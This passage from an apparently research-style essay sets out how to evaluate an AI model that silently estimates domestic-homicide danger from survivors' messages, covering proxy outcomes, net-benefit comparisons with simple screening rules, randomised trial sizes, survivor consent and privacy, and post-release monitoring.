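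### Substitutes for millions of users

Near-lethal violence is the most obvious outcome to measure instead of killings. If 1% of users suffer such an attack within a year, a study would need about 24,600 people to observe 246 cases, or 41,000 if two fifths drop out, as they did in Oklahoma. But the study would lose many of its most important cases, because women who have gone into hiding are hard to reach and women who have been killed can't respond. The danger signs for attacks that women survive may also differ from those for killings.

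Researchers could also reconstruct messages from official reviews of domestic homicides. One team would list the facts known a week before each killing, and another team, without knowing how the case ended, would write what the woman might have typed. Both teams would do the same for abused women who weren't killed. Researchers could feasibly do this for several hundred cases. Hindsight would affect the results, though, because officials search harder for warning signs after a death. The files also contain facts that no woman would mention when asking an assistant about a lease.

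Because the researchers decide how many killings to include, this method can test how well an assistant ranks cases by danger, but not whether its probability estimates are calibrated. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* warns that studies built this way overestimate accuracy, often because half the people in them had the outcome being predicted.

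The third option is to ask survivors for permission to link their chats to hotline, hospital, police and death records. This is the only substitute that uses real messages and real outcomes. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* used linked records to predict self-harm or suicide within 30 days among about 28,000 people in New South Wales receiving treatment for opioid dependence. But survivors who agree to linkage are probably more likely than others to be in touch with services already. The records would also miss attacks that nobody reported, and the services might prevent some of the violence.

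Since each method is biased in a different way, similar results from all of them would be much more convincing than a good result from one. An assistant that did well only on the reconstructed messages would probably be responding to clues that hindsight had introduced into them.

### Beating a rule with one question

An assistant's estimates are useful only if they lead to better decisions than a simple rule would. Riley and colleagues recommend measuring this with net benefit, which counts the correct flags and subtracts a penalty for each needless one. The penalty depends on the risk at which an action becomes worthwhile. If that risk is 1 in 5,000, reaching one woman who would be killed justifies disturbing 4,999 others, so the penalty for each needless flag is 1/4,999 of the credit for a correct one.

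The table applies this to a million abused women, of whom partners will kill 100 within a year.

| Who gets the action | Correct flags | Needless flags | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 999,900 | −100 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anyone whose partner has choked her | 50 | 99,990 | 30 |
| Anyone the Danger Assessment flags, at its best accuracy | 79 | 139,986 | 51 |
| Anyone the Danger Assessment flags, in the weaker of two later tests | 69 | 439,956 | −19 |

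At its best, the 20-question form clearly beats the single question about choking. With the accuracy from the weaker later test, it is worse than doing nothing, even though it finds more of the women who will be killed than the single question does. (The figures for choking come from Campbell's original study, so they are probably optimistic too.)

Which approach does better also depends on the action. For a sentence worth including once the risk reaches 1 in 50,000, giving it to everyone scores 80 and using the form at its best accuracy scores 76. A developer therefore couldn't rely on an AUC alone and would have to state which action the rating controls and the risk at which that action becomes worthwhile, then compare net benefit at that risk.

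Advocates should take the outcome test under two conditions. In one, they would read the same messages as the assistant and estimate the danger from those alone. In the other, they could ask the survivor a few questions first. If the assistant matched the advocates who only read, but those who asked questions did far better, that would be a reason for the assistant to ask questions too.

### Comparing the answers in a trial

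An accurate estimate can still lead to an unhelpful answer, so the last test would randomly assign consenting survivors to one of three assistants. The first would adjust its answers to a silent estimate of danger, the second would give everyone the same safety information, and the third would give that information and also ask openly about danger. If the silent version helped survivors more than the standard information alone but no more than asking openly, there would be no case for keeping the estimate secret.

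The New Zealand trial by Koziol-McLain and colleagues is the closest model. It measured violence and depression for a year, but a chatbot trial should also record whether people contacted a service, what they did to protect themselves and whether the reply caused harm, such as a partner finding the conversation, a survivor leaving in a hurry or a survivor deciding not to seek help because the reply seemed calm. *A tailored online safety and health intervention* (Ford-Gilboe, Varcoe and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar Canadian trial, which also measures women's confidence in their ability to plan for safety.

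User satisfaction shouldn't decide the result. In the New Zealand trial, about nine in ten of the women asked said they would recommend the site, but the tailored version reduced violence only for Māori women. Koziol-McLain and colleagues suspect that the detailed initial questions about violence made women in both groups more aware of it, which could have hidden some of the tailored site's benefit. A chatbot trial should therefore keep its initial questionnaire short, especially because one of the versions it compares mostly asks questions.

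No realistic trial could measure an assistant's effect on killings. Even if one version halved the rate from 1 in 10,000 people, researchers would need about 470,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Contact with services is far easier to study, because detecting a rise from 22% to 25% in the share of people who make contact would take about 3,100 people per group.

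That calculation assumes that each user would get a different answer from each version. If the estimate changes the answer for only 14% of users, the other 86% dilute any effect, and the trial would need about 160,000 people per group. A better design would calculate the estimate for everyone in both the silent and standard groups, then compare only the people whose answer it would change. Researchers would still have to recruit about 22,000 people per group to find 3,100 whose answer would change.

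A trial can't fully reproduce the secrecy, because participants have to know that some versions assess danger. They could agree not to be told which version they had, as the New Zealand women did. This would test whether the altered answers help, but it wouldn't show how people react when they discover an assessment they never agreed to.

### Whose messages, and with whose consent

All four tests need survivors' words or something close to them. Thomas and colleagues relied on the crisis line's terms of service for consent, and an ethics committee approved this. The users included girls as young as 14, who had written to the line during a crisis and may never have read the terms. Survivors could face worse consequences if someone recognised their story, so a developer should ask for their consent separately and make clear that refusing won't affect the help they get.

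Making that request before a woman gets an answer about her lease would put pressure on her, and emailing it to her a week later might alert her partner. The safest time is probably at the end of the conversation, after she has the information she wanted and has said that her partner can't see the screen. Researchers should contact her again only through an account that she alone can open, as in the New Zealand trial.

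Researchers can avoid some of these risks by not using private chats. Meiklejohn and colleagues reworded every Reddit post and changed names, ages and other details. Prakash and colleagues tested only single replies to existing questions because they feared that long test conversations could retraumatise survivors. Advocates can write enough realistic messages for the extraction and paired tests, so only the outcome test and the trial need real users.

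In those studies, consent has to cover the possibility that the woman dies. She should be able to decide in advance whether researchers may still read her messages and whether her family may see them. The researchers should store her identity separately from her words and delete the link once they know the outcome, because a court could demand whatever they keep. In the US, federally funded services would also have to follow their own consent rules before sharing her records.

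Koziol-McLain and colleagues' safety procedures are a good minimum for a chatbot study. Their staff had instructions for responding to distress and to calls from a participant's partner or children, and they monitored the news for serious attacks. An independent committee reviewed the data about every six months. A chatbot study that recruited thousands of people would need more frequent reviews, and the reviewers would need the power to stop one version of the chatbot if it seemed to be causing harm.

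### After release

A pass applies only to the version tested. When Weilnhammer and colleagues compared newer and older models from four families, overall accuracy had risen by 25 percentage points in one family and fallen by 5 in another, while changes in emergency detection were small and inconsistent. They also tested the models without the hidden instructions and safety filters that companies add to their products. A developer should therefore repeat the extraction and paired tests on the finished product after every update, and include some unpublished messages, since a model may have seen the published ones in training.

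Complaints are a weak safeguard for silent assessment, because a woman can't report a rating she never saw. Advocates are better placed to notice dangerous replies, and a developer could give them a direct way to report those that clients show them. Panels that review domestic homicides could also start asking whether the victim had talked to a chatbot and, where the law and her family allow it, what replies she received.

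The developer should decide before release what would make it turn the estimates off, such as a failed paired test in one language or a handful of confirmed cases in which a low rating removed a warning. It already has a safe fallback, since it can send everyone the standard message from the trial the same day.
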